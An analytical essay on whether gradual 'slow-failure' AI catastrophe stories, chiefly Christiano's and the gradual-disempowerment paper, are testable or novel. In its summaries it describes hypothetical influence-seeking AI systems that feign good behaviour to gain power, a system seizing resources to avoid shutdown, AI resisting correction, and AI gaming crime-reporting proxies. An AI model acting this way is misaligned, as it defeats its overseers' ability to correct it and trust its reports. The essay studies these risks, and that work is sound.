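# Are slow-failure AI stories testable, and do they describe anything new?

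## What the slow-failure stories say

Slow-failure stories describe how humans could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) step by step, without a sudden takeover. In the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, a single, very capable system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In the slow version, companies, parliaments and police forces keep operating, and many people do well for a long time, but humans gradually lose the ability to change their society's direction.

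Researchers have written several versions of the slow-failure story since 2019. The idea had reached general news by October 2026, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours notes in its summary, *Gradual disempowerment*, that people who take the idea seriously still disagree about how worrying it is and how it relates to other concerns about AI.

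### Proxies and misalignment

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure. For example, city officials who want safe streets count reported crimes. That number can fall because the police prevented crimes or because more crimes went uncounted, and the number alone does not show which happened.

Washington, D.C. offers a recent example that doesn't involve AI. According to the *MPD Interim Report* (2025) from the Republican-led US House Oversight Committee, police commanders testified that superiors had pressed and even instructed them to record crimes as lesser offenses, which the department's public daily report leaves out. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reported for the Associated Press that the city's inspector general had reviewed data from 2015 to 2025 and found that the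 department's controls on crime reporting had broken down, but had not indicated fraud or intent. The motive is therefore in dispute, but either way the published figures were an unreliable guide to how safe the city was.

A proxy can also err in the other direction. In *Juking the Stats*, Gibilisco and Horz (2026) model an enforcer who chooses how hard to work and what to report. The report is also a signal about the enforcer, so honest reporting is not always the enforcer's best choice. They work out when the enforcer will report too little crime and when too much.

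An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a police department trains a system to reduce reported crime, and the system learns to make complaints harder to file because that lowers the number faster than patrols do. The system is misaligned, because the department wanted residents to be safer. Now suppose the police chief cares only about the figures, and the system improves them as he asked. The residents are still no safer, but the system is not misaligned, because it did what its user intended. Much of the disagreement over slow-failure stories depends on which of these two situations a writer has in mind.

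### Christiano's two endings

Later writers keep returning to the slow-failure story in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Alignment research is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano describes the two problems he considers most important if that attempt fails. He expects them to interact, and expects both to be worse if AI progresses quickly.

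Part I contrasts two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't be done that way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Reducing reported crime differs from preventing crime in the same way, as does increasing wealth on paper from increasing real control over resources. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, searches through enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well, so it widens the gap between what people can achieve with a score and without one. Institutions already favor what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency.

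The proxies then diverge from what people wanted. Companies pursue profit at first by giving customers something of value, but eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to change the world with their money end up with advisers who merely persuade them that they have. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while the public becomes less able to see what the problems are.

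For a while, people in this story notice the failures, choose better measures and ban particular abuses. But the system grows too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the repairs to AI as well, and that AI also learns by trial and error to meet a measurable target. Later attempts at large reforms have to contend with millions of systems optimizing for simple goals. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. In what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," humans end up as one influence on the future among many, and not an especially strong one.

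Critics have targeted several of Christiano's concessions. He writes that there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails." He grants that "people really will be getting richer for a while," and lists the appearance of prosperity among the goals the system optimizes for. He thinks the loss of control would look much like "corporate lobbying against the public interest" in the short term, and that educated people would legitimately disagree about whether AI systems were pursuing anything worse than shareholders or corrupt officials already do. He also says that none of his concerns are novel.

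Part II is about influence-seeking systems, meaning AI systems that act to gain and keep power over outcomes. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply malice. Christiano's examples from outside AI include living organisms and companies obsessed with growth. He worries that training could produce such systems by accident. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because developers deploy the systems that do. Developers then can't tell from the score alone whether a system is seeking influence or simply doing its job.

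Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gives a reason on each side. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target, so a search might find an influence-seeking goal more often. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to improve its score. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

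Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to remove once present. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Whoever polices the systems has to understand them better than the systems understand the policing. When AI reasons better than people do, that job must go to AI, which then needs policing for the same reason.

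In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang," little would look wrong for a long time. Influence-seeking systems would make money for their owners and give sensible advice, because this would lead people to give them more decisions to make. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid a shutdown. People would broadly understand the danger, but the fixes would be expensive and the size of the risk hard to estimate. If people deal well with the small failures, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack would then start a cascade of failures, and humans would lose control completely.

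Part II is a slow-failure story only until its last stage. Christiano also allows for a quieter ending, in which military leaders one day issue an order and find that nothing happens. He does not commit to any of these details, and writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), also describes a slow build-up that ends suddenly. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, lost jobs and eroded rights have built up over years. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then brings down markets, public order and finally peace between states.

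### Gradual disempowerment

The 2025 version puts the main trouble in the institutions that use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, develop the concept of gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people once they no longer need human work and participation. The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems shape everyone's future, and so far they have broadly given people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
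2. Two things have kept these systems on course. One is deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is the systems' dependence on human labor and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. As AI replaces human labor and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will go after those rewards more effectively than people did.
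5. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others. Economic power, for example, shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells, and these in turn alter how the economy works.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people lose their influence over these systems for good. The paper counts that as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and also any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

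The slow-failure stories rest on the idea that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people. A government that lives on taxes from wages and relies on human soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep its population healthy, schooled and fairly content, even if nobody elected it. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them. Cultures have faced a similar limit, because a way of life that left people unable to work or feed themselves would not have lasted. If AI does the work, each of these reasons weakens, even if no one repeals a law or cancels an election.

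Kulveit and colleagues argue that the deliberate controls weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so their choices as consumers count for less. Politicians may still make the decisions in name, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is.

Unlike Part I, gradual disempowerment does not require misaligned AI. In Part I the AI systems aim at the wrong things, which Christiano presents as a consequence of failed alignment. In gradual disempowerment, every system could follow the instructions of the company or ministry that runs it, and people could still lose out because the company and the ministry would have less and less reason to care about them. 80,000 Hours describes the risk as one that may remain even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming. In the police example, the chief still wants good figures and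 gets them, but the department no longer needs officers from the city or taxes from its residents, so the chief has little to fear from their anger.

The two accounts overlap. Christiano also expects AI to amplify institutions' existing bad incentives, which is close to the fourth claim in the list. One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks the most distinctive form of the new story resembles Christiano's whimper, "perhaps with somewhat better alignment," and doubts that the argument works if AI is fully aligned.

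In the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, all of humanity has lost control of events, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. Power concentration, in which a few people gain control over the rest, is a different outcome, although the same loss of jobs and bargaining power could lead to it.

### The objections

Critics have raised six main objections to these stories.

- The stories are too vague to test, since they name no date, no threshold and no event whose absence would count against them.
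- Every outcome can be made to fit, because rising wealth, public calm and even successful repairs all appear in the stories as things to expect on the way to failure.
- Gamed statistics, captured regulators and unresponsive officials are old problems of markets and bureaucracies, and the stories merely give them a new name.
- The economics of delegation, as the economist Robin Hanson argues, gives no reason to expect disaster merely because the agents who work for people become smarter than the people they work for.
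- No separate risk remains, or at most a much less likely one, once misaligned AI and power concentration are set aside, as the critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues.
- Slow problems give societies time to understand and respond to them, an expectation that fits the "normal technology" thesis of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on which AI will spread at a pace institutions can manage, much as electricity and the internet did.

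## The objection that the stories are too vague to test

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because a single black swan would refute it. A horoscope that predicts "a week of changes" is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could contradict it, because every week brings some change. Critics suspect that slow-failure stories are more like the horoscope.

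A forecast can fail Popper's test just because it has no date. A prediction that humans will lose control of their societies by 2060 would be wrong if people were plainly still in charge that year. Without the year, nothing could refute it, because the loss might always come later. Many slow-failure stories predict even less, since they describe what could happen, or what would happen if alignment failed. Warnings often take this form, though. If an engineer says a dam could burst, the fact that it is still standing doesn't refute her. Her warning depends on her reasons, such as cracks in the concrete, which other engineers can check.

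Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, argued around 1970 that scientists rarely drop a large theory over one observation that contradicts it, and are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody found. Lakatos concluded that people should judge a broad research programme over time, by whether its revisions lead to new predictions that come true or only explain away failures.

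His standard suits the slow-failure stories better than Popper's because the stories are a family of claims about how institutions behave, and researchers have been revising them since 2019. By this standard, early versions can be vague if later ones make predictions.

### Four kinds of vagueness

Critics who call the stories vague may mean that it is unclear what "control" means, who loses it, when, or how much of it must be lost.

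The most basic ambiguity is what control means. Christiano's Part I ends with people losing "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory." Kulveit and colleagues write of humans who cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." Readers have to decide for themselves what counts as real or meaningful influence. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control first. They add that the literature often blurs the difference between losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to influence the world in the ways people want.

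It also matters who is supposed to lose control, which could be one person, the voters of one country, or all of humanity, including its presidents and billionaires. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, devotes one of its four parts to analyzing the idea of disempowerment. If researchers found that most citizens had lost influence while the heads of a few AI companies had gained it, this power concentration would confirm a forecast about citizens but not one about humanity.

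The stories mostly lack dates. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, six sentences begin with the word "eventually," and no sentence gives a year. The word "gradual" doesn't specify a pace either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* puts the word in quotation marks and treats the process as the baseline course of events as AI reaches and then passes human ability.

Writers also disagree about how much has to be lost for the outcome to count as a catastrophe. Christiano's quiet ending leaves human values as one force among many, whereas *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long. A sharp threshold, for example a fall in world output below some figure, would let observers agree on whether a catastrophe had happened, but this one would miss the outcome of most slow-failure stories, because output rises in them.

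Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try writing the threshold problem as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is how much AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, limit and interrupt those systems, and G is the gap between the two. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand for an idea and can't be calculated. Even if the gap could be measured, that wouldn't establish the size at which it becomes unsafe. The gap could widen while safeguards were still more than adequate, or hold steady at a level that was already unsafe.

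### Whether people have any control to lose

One commenter in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment goes further, arguing that the claim that people will lose control assumes they have it now, and nobody has defined what they have. In the strongest sense, humanity has control if whatever everyone chooses will happen. The commenter thinks weaker versions are already false. Suppose most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. Laws and procedures protect the company, so the majority can't reliably make it do this. Even a supermajority probably couldn't, and certainly not quickly. The commenter adds that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with either so far.

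One reply was that supermajorities can do such things fairly reliably when they care enough. In the United States, they could elect a Congress that passes a law, probably with a president who agrees with them. Supermajorities that fail usually don't include the powerful, and their failure would show that some humans have much more power than others, not that humans as a whole have lost it. The commenter answered that this route was already failing in parts of the United States, that representatives often don't want what their voters want, and that it is serious in itself if most people have already lost control.

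Another reply argued that the point about AI was wrong for the last couple of years, and wrong for longer if one counts every technology that processes information and models people to turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. The two sides then roughly agreed that any such trend was at most a few decades old. The reply also mentioned that defenders of gradual disempowerment are divided. Some see it as a continuation of historical trends, while others, such as the computer scientist David Duvenaud, stress that things change once humans become redundant. This division affects how the idea could be tested, because existing records are evidence about a continuing trend but can show much less about a break that hasn't happened yet.

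The data-centre example proves less than the commenter suggests. People with only partial control can still lose some of it. A slow process also doesn't show that voters are powerless, because they may well want courts and procedures that stop a majority from closing a business overnight. And Kulveit and colleagues claim only that large social systems have broadly served people so far, which can be true even if citizens can't command outcomes. But the commenter is right that a loss has to be measured from a starting level, so anyone who wants to test for one has to say what people can achieve today.

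### Why the stories leave out details

The arithmetic supports Christiano's point that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following the one before, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power). Adding details can only lower the figure. A general claim covers many scenarios, so it can be probable even when each one is improbable. One reviewer of *What failure looks like* conceded that it was "light on concrete details" but found its abstract stories more convincing as descriptions of the future than the usual alternatives.

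This explains why a careful writer might leave out names and dates, but it doesn't make the story testable. Popper pointed out that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is, because it can be wrong in more ways. For example, "something will go wrong sooner or later" is nearly certain, but we learn almost nothing from it.

Adding detail can also change the story. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020) summarizes Christiano's post and the comments on it, and warns that most of its errors are probably where it tries to be more concrete than the original. In Christiano's version people really do get richer for a while, whereas in the summary the figures for growth, crime and life satisfaction all look excellent while nothing new gets built, crime continues and people are miserable. Real gains in living standards would therefore be evidence against the summary's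 version but not against Christiano's.

The summary also presents the stories only as descriptions of failure, without probabilities or a plan for avoiding it. It calls the failures very general and leaves open how far civilization is already collapsing because of them. It suggests investigating this by studying how often earlier technologies caused a loss of control and how often machine learning already has.

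A defender can gain precision by testing the steps of a scenario separately. For permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence in which AI systems take over important decisions, people's ability to act weakens, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. If a government lets AI approve benefit claims, it has taken the first step, but investigators can check whether it still has the right to overrule the system, the means to replace it and a parliament that can change the arrangement.

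### Clarke's attempt to fill the gaps

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke called Part I "quite thin on some important details." AI doesn't directly kill everyone in that story. It is an existential risk in its own right only if the bad outcome lasts, and Christiano had not made clear why people couldn't reverse it. A state in which reversing a change has become impossible or too costly is known as lock-in. Clarke proposes five mechanisms that could produce it:

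- **Short-term incentives:** A company or police department that refuses to use AI falls behind those that use it, even if all of them would be better off refusing together.
- **Regulatory capture:** People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- **Genuine ambiguity:** Informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and the side that thinks all is well has better numbers to point to.
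- **Dependency and deskilling:** Society can't run without the systems, and people no longer learn the skills they would need to replace them.
- **Opposition:** The AI systems resist correction, because it would lower the scores they work to raise.

The first three mechanisms delay a correction, and Clarke relies on the last two to explain why the delay might become permanent.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. A tribe that sold land for guns and metal tools benefited, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had much of the control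 over the country's future. Clarke also discusses climate change and the adoption of farming, but calls the three precedents together far from decisive. The mechanisms did damage in all three cases, so these cases can't show how often societies escape it. Clarke recommends looking for cases where societies did escape.

The mechanisms give investigators something to look for, and deskilling is the most concrete. Clarke expects that if AI did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and businesspeople, societies would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train humans for those jobs. Investigators could check this by counting medical schools. If AI did most medical work for a generation and the schools stayed full, there would be good reason to doubt this part of the account.

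Applying the mechanisms to real cases is harder. Clarke's example of short-term incentives was American police departments that kept using crime-prediction software despite its bias against people of color. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that this might not be an example. Someone who weighed all the long-term effects might still prefer less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm to more crime, higher costs and biased humans. Clarke agreed that this was a good point. They agreed about the software but found it hard to decide whether the case counted as a failure.

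Clarke leaves open how bad the locked-in world would be, and lists possibilities ranging from human extinction to a world much better than today's. Clarke thinks Christiano probably meant a world that is better than ours but in which human values are only one of many influences. An observer in that world who compared it with 2019 would find improvement nearly everywhere. They could recognize the failure only by comparing their world with the future people could have had, which no one can observe.

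Clarke also wanted a reputable literature that roughly predicts what the early warning signs would look like. Lakatos would have asked for the same thing. Five years later, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* still called for concrete cases.

### A definition of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or set of states, that someone wants, so the definition doesn't depend on controlling any particular machine. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery with a single ticket wasn't in control either, because she couldn't do it reliably.

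Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it always belongs to someone at some level. Their example is the *Titanic*. If four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost those compartments but kept the ship afloat, but five flooded and they lost the ship. Some passengers lost their luggage and reached America late, but they survived, so they kept control of what mattered most to them.

This answers part of the data-centre argument, because voters who can't close one building on demand may still be able to steer their country. Chin and colleagues hold that absolute control neither exists nor is necessary. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock in the sense that matters to him, even though he doesn't command each sheep.

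Two observers can both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether people have control. They would agree if the goal were to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C, since both can read a thermometer. But suppose that two-thirds of voters want the data centre closed. One observer considers this a plausible goal, sees that the voters don't get it, and concludes that they lack control. The other thinks that closing it at once was never plausible under the law, but that passing a new law within two years is, and concludes that they have control. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, and they acknowledge that attributing goals to a large group can be "rather subjective."

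Another weakness of the definition is that which goals are plausible changes over long periods. Chin and colleagues point out that landing on the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history but became one by the middle of the twentieth century. Goals can also stop being plausible. If voters lose the power to close data centres, closing one is no longer a plausible goal, and failing to do it no longer counts as a lack of control. Chin and colleagues cover some of these cases by counting the loss of the ability to set goals as a loss of control. An observer could cover more by writing down in advance whose goals count, which goals, how long people have to achieve them and how often they must succeed. Two observers could then agree on the result, even if they still disagreed about the choice of goals. Researchers who propose numerical indicators of human influence have to make the same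 choices.

The definition is easier to apply to the parts of control than to control as a whole. Chin and colleagues think that staying in control takes four things: setting and revising goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and subordinate goals that serve the main ones. Observers of Washington's crime figures could argue endlessly about whether residents had lost control of their police, but after the inspector general's review they could agree much more easily that the sensing had failed. AI had no part in that failure, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. Finding one is therefore little evidence that humanity is on its way to losing control permanently.

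Sienicki and Sienicki define the end state, permanent disempowerment, as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. "Meaningful" and "realistic" again leave room for disagreement. "Permanently" causes a different problem. A recovery would refute the claim that the loss was permanent, so this part of the definition does meet Popper's standard, but people living through a permanent loss could never confirm that it was permanent, because they couldn't rule out a later recovery.

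### The same complaint about the normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's rival view draws the same objection. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the core of their view. Many steps lie between a new AI capability and its effects on society, and benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to shape the results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers, who already think about technology this way, find it "almost tautological." They write that the core is this account of causes, not any specific effect AI might have. A commenter on their original essay asked what could refute the thesis if fast and slow adoption and large and small harms all count as normal.

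Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe the future in detail. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI quickly becoming superintelligent, has pressed them to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of an answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within their opponents' worldview, and that their own thesis is as much a recommendation as a prediction. Christiano also declined to give details, but because he thought they would make his account less likely to be true.

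Still, *AI as Normal Technology* makes some testable predictions. It predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so a sudden transformation of the whole economy would count against it. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. People can score the geopolitical forecasts, although they could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, have also joined efforts to agree with the *AI 2027* team on indicators that might settle their dispute.

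Vagueness is therefore a poor reason to prefer the normal technology thesis to the slow-failure stories. If Narayanan and Kapoor can defend a general account of causes without supplying scenarios, so can Christiano and Kulveit. But that doesn't make the stories easier to test. Their defenders still need to make predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to fail.

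## The objection that every outcome is made to fit

A prediction can support the slow-failure stories only if its failure would count against them, and critics doubt that defenders would ever accept a failed prediction as evidence against the stories. When companies capture regulators or police chiefs manipulate their figures, a defender can call this the start of the decline. When life improves, the defender can answer that Christiano expected people to get richer for a while. When governments fix small failures, the defender can cite his warning that fixing them might leave the world without a larger alarm.

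A claim becomes self-sealing when its defenders treat apparent counter-evidence as further support. This is worse than vagueness, because someone defending a vague claim can still admit that some evidence counts against it.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the sudden-takeover story that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It objects to a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact." The objection is, if anything, stronger against slow-failure stories, because their defenders have years of ordinary history to fit to the theory before anything unmistakable happens.

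### Where Christiano leaves room

Each of the defender's answers has some basis in *What failure looks like*. Christiano compares the early loss of control to corporate lobbying and to "principal-agent problems in human institutions," in which officials or employees serve themselves instead of the people they work for. Every country has such problems every year, so a reader who treats them as early signs will always find some.

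Good economic news fits the story either as a real gain before the loss of control or as a mere appearance of prosperity. Protest fits too, since Christiano expects "significant populist pushes for reform" that mostly "won't be well-directed." If the public stays calm, a defender could say that people are contented or deceived. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that later stories of gradual failure contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to neutralise or placate people who might resist.

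The passage most open to this objection is in Part II, where influence-seeking systems start out "looking as innocuous as possible," so good behavior doesn't distinguish them from safe ones. Barnett and colleagues criticize similar reasoning by Yudkowsky and Soares with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

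Christiano doesn't cite any of these observations as support, though. He makes the weaker claim that they could happen without refuting his story. For example, just before his remark about warnings, he says that people may not manage a response until they get a clear warning shot. He is arguing that waiting for one would be dangerous, which implies that a lack of warnings is poor evidence of safety. It would be self-sealing to go further and call the lack of warnings evidence of danger, but Christiano doesn't do this.

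Critics can also overstate how far the outcomes conflict. A country can have both rising incomes and falsified crime figures. A defender who predicts both is making a more specific prediction than one who predicts only one of them, and it has more ways to be wrong. The objection is valid when a defender counts an observation as support but would also have counted its absence as support.

### The test in probabilities

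Downey's *Absence of Evidence* gives the usual definition of evidence, which is that an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation provides almost no support, however well it fits the story.

Suppose a reader gives a slow-failure story a 20% chance of being true. The observation is that within five years investigators catch a large police force using AI to flatter its crime figures. The reader puts the probability of this at 0.90 if the story is true. But police forces falsified figures long before they had AI, so the reader puts it at 0.85 even if the story is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.85, or about 1.06. One way to see what follows is to imagine 1,000 possible futures in these proportions:

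| | Story true | Story false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 180 | 680 | 860 |
| No scandal | 20 | 120 | 140 |

If the scandal happens, the actual future is one of the 860 in the first row. The story is true in 180 of these, so the reader's belief should rise by about one percentage point, to about 21%. If five years pass without a scandal, the actual future is one of the 140 in the second row, and belief should fall by about six points, to about 14%. The rise is smaller than the fall because the reader already confidently expected the scandal.

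The reader would need about 25 independent observations of this kind to move from 20% to 50%. Scandals in 25 police forces that had all bought the same software, or faced the same government pressure, would count for much less.

The same table shows why an observation and its absence can't both support a claim. If a defender said that a scandal would raise belief from 20% to 21% and that five clean years would raise it to 22%, belief would end up above 20% in all 1,000 futures. Someone who knows this in advance should already give the story more than a 20% chance.

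Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, states the rule as a formula, where H is the hypothesis, E the observation and ¬E its absence:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

P(H|E) means the probability of H once someone has observed E. The reader's present belief in H is an average of the two beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. With the reader's numbers, 0.20 is roughly 0.21 × 0.86 plus 0.14 × 0.14. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so if one outcome would raise the reader's belief, the other must lower it. If neither outcome would change that belief, the observation isn't evidence about H.

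So Yudkowsky helped write the doom story that Barnett and colleagues call unfalsifiable, and he is also a well-known advocate of the rule against such stories.

### When calm looks ominous

Yudkowsky's historical example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They held both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Anyone who followed a single trial saw only one of these inferences, and it might have seemed reasonable. Spee could see the pattern because he had known many of the accused. Readers of slow-failure stories have a similar difficulty, since they may find a scandal treated as a sign of decline in one essay and a good year explained away in another. Defenders can help by writing down in advance which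 observations would count against their stories.

A more recent case is easier to defend. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco on whether Japanese Americans were a danger to the country. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation," because he thought a Fifth Column, a secret organization of saboteurs, was waiting for the right moment. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky answers that a Fifth Column might well hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if no Fifth Column exists, so the absence of sabotage was evidence against one.

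This answer compares only two possibilities. A commenter on the essay lists three: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs who act alone, and a disciplined organization that chooses its time. Suppose someone gives these probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and thinks the chance of a quiet winter is 100% under the first, 30% under the second and 90% under the third. After a quiet winter, the probabilities become about 65%, 12% and 23%. The disciplined organization becomes slightly more likely because the quiet winter is such strong evidence against scattered saboteurs. In this limited sense, Warren could have been reasoning correctly.

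But the chance that there are saboteurs of any kind has still fallen, from 50% to 35%. An act of sabotage would have cut the chance of a disciplined organization from 20% to about 9%, so to be consistent, Warren would have had to take a bombed railway as a sign that no secret organization was waiting.

The same arithmetic applies to influence-seeking AI. Years of good behavior could make patient influence-seekers somewhat more likely while making influence-seekers in general less likely. But if a system then clumsily grabs resources, that is evidence against the patient kind. A defender who cites both the good behavior and the grab as signs of patient influence-seekers makes the mistake Warren would have made if he had also cited sabotage. Similarly, if people fail to notice slow decline, public contentment is weaker evidence that all is well, but it doesn't become evidence of decline.

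### Explaining why people avoid the argument

Supporters can also count disagreement as evidence for these stories. Jan Kulveit, first author of the gradual disempowerment paper, wrote separately about how people react to it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He is puzzled that thoughtful people who readily discuss other catastrophic AI risks keep avoiding this one, and he describes several ways they do so.

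In the "shell game," people respond to a problem in one part of society by relying on another part to solve it. When told that automation could strip people of economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When told that a state might care less about people whose work and taxes it no longer needs, they answer that culture and democracy will prevent this. When told that culture might drift as well, they look to economics or government for a solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems are weakened at once as they stop depending on humans.

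In the "flinch," people shift their attention to something more familiar. One researcher may want to discuss whether machines will outcompete humans even at giving massages, while another treats the argument as a version of an older story, such as Christiano's. Some alignment researchers leave the problem to future AI because they think aligned systems will solve it and that without alignment everyone is doomed anyway. Kulveit replies that those systems may not be aligned to ordinary people, because companies and governments will have built them in institutions that weaker AI has already changed. He also points to incentives, since AI companies have plans for technical risks but little influence over the wider economy, and research careers and grants favor established ways of thinking about AI risk.

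Kulveit presents this as his own impression, not his coauthors' view. He says he doesn't mean it as criticism, and ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is really going on.

Several commenters offered simpler explanations for why people dismiss the argument. One had read only the paper's summary and found the scenario unlikely, partly because they expected more concentrated power and faster progress. This reader told Kulveit that he was wrong to psychoanalyze people, because most of them would reject the idea after a short summary whether or not it was right. Kulveit answered that he was writing about how people engage with the argument, and that most people ignore most arguments anyway. Another commenter thought busy readers dismiss work that takes a lot of effort to evaluate. Kulveit said the introduction takes ten minutes, but the commenter, who knew the authors and had spent 20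 to 30 minutes on the paper, hadn't found it easy.

The shell-game point holds up best against these replies because it concerns a gap in an argument and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. One commenter said that every specialist may assume the problem gets solved in a field they know less about. Defenders still have to show that the gap exists. If a state would keep serving its citizens for reasons unrelated to their labor, then relying on the state isn't a shell game. Another commenter suggested drawing a causal diagram of the whole system so that critics could point to a missing arrow.

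The flinch is harder to use fairly because it looks so much like an objection. Whether people will keep some paid work bears directly on the claim that institutions will stop needing them, so an economist who asks about massages may be avoiding the argument or checking its first premise. Kulveit's description fits both. Another commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them, and explaining that commenter's motives, even correctly, wouldn't answer the question.

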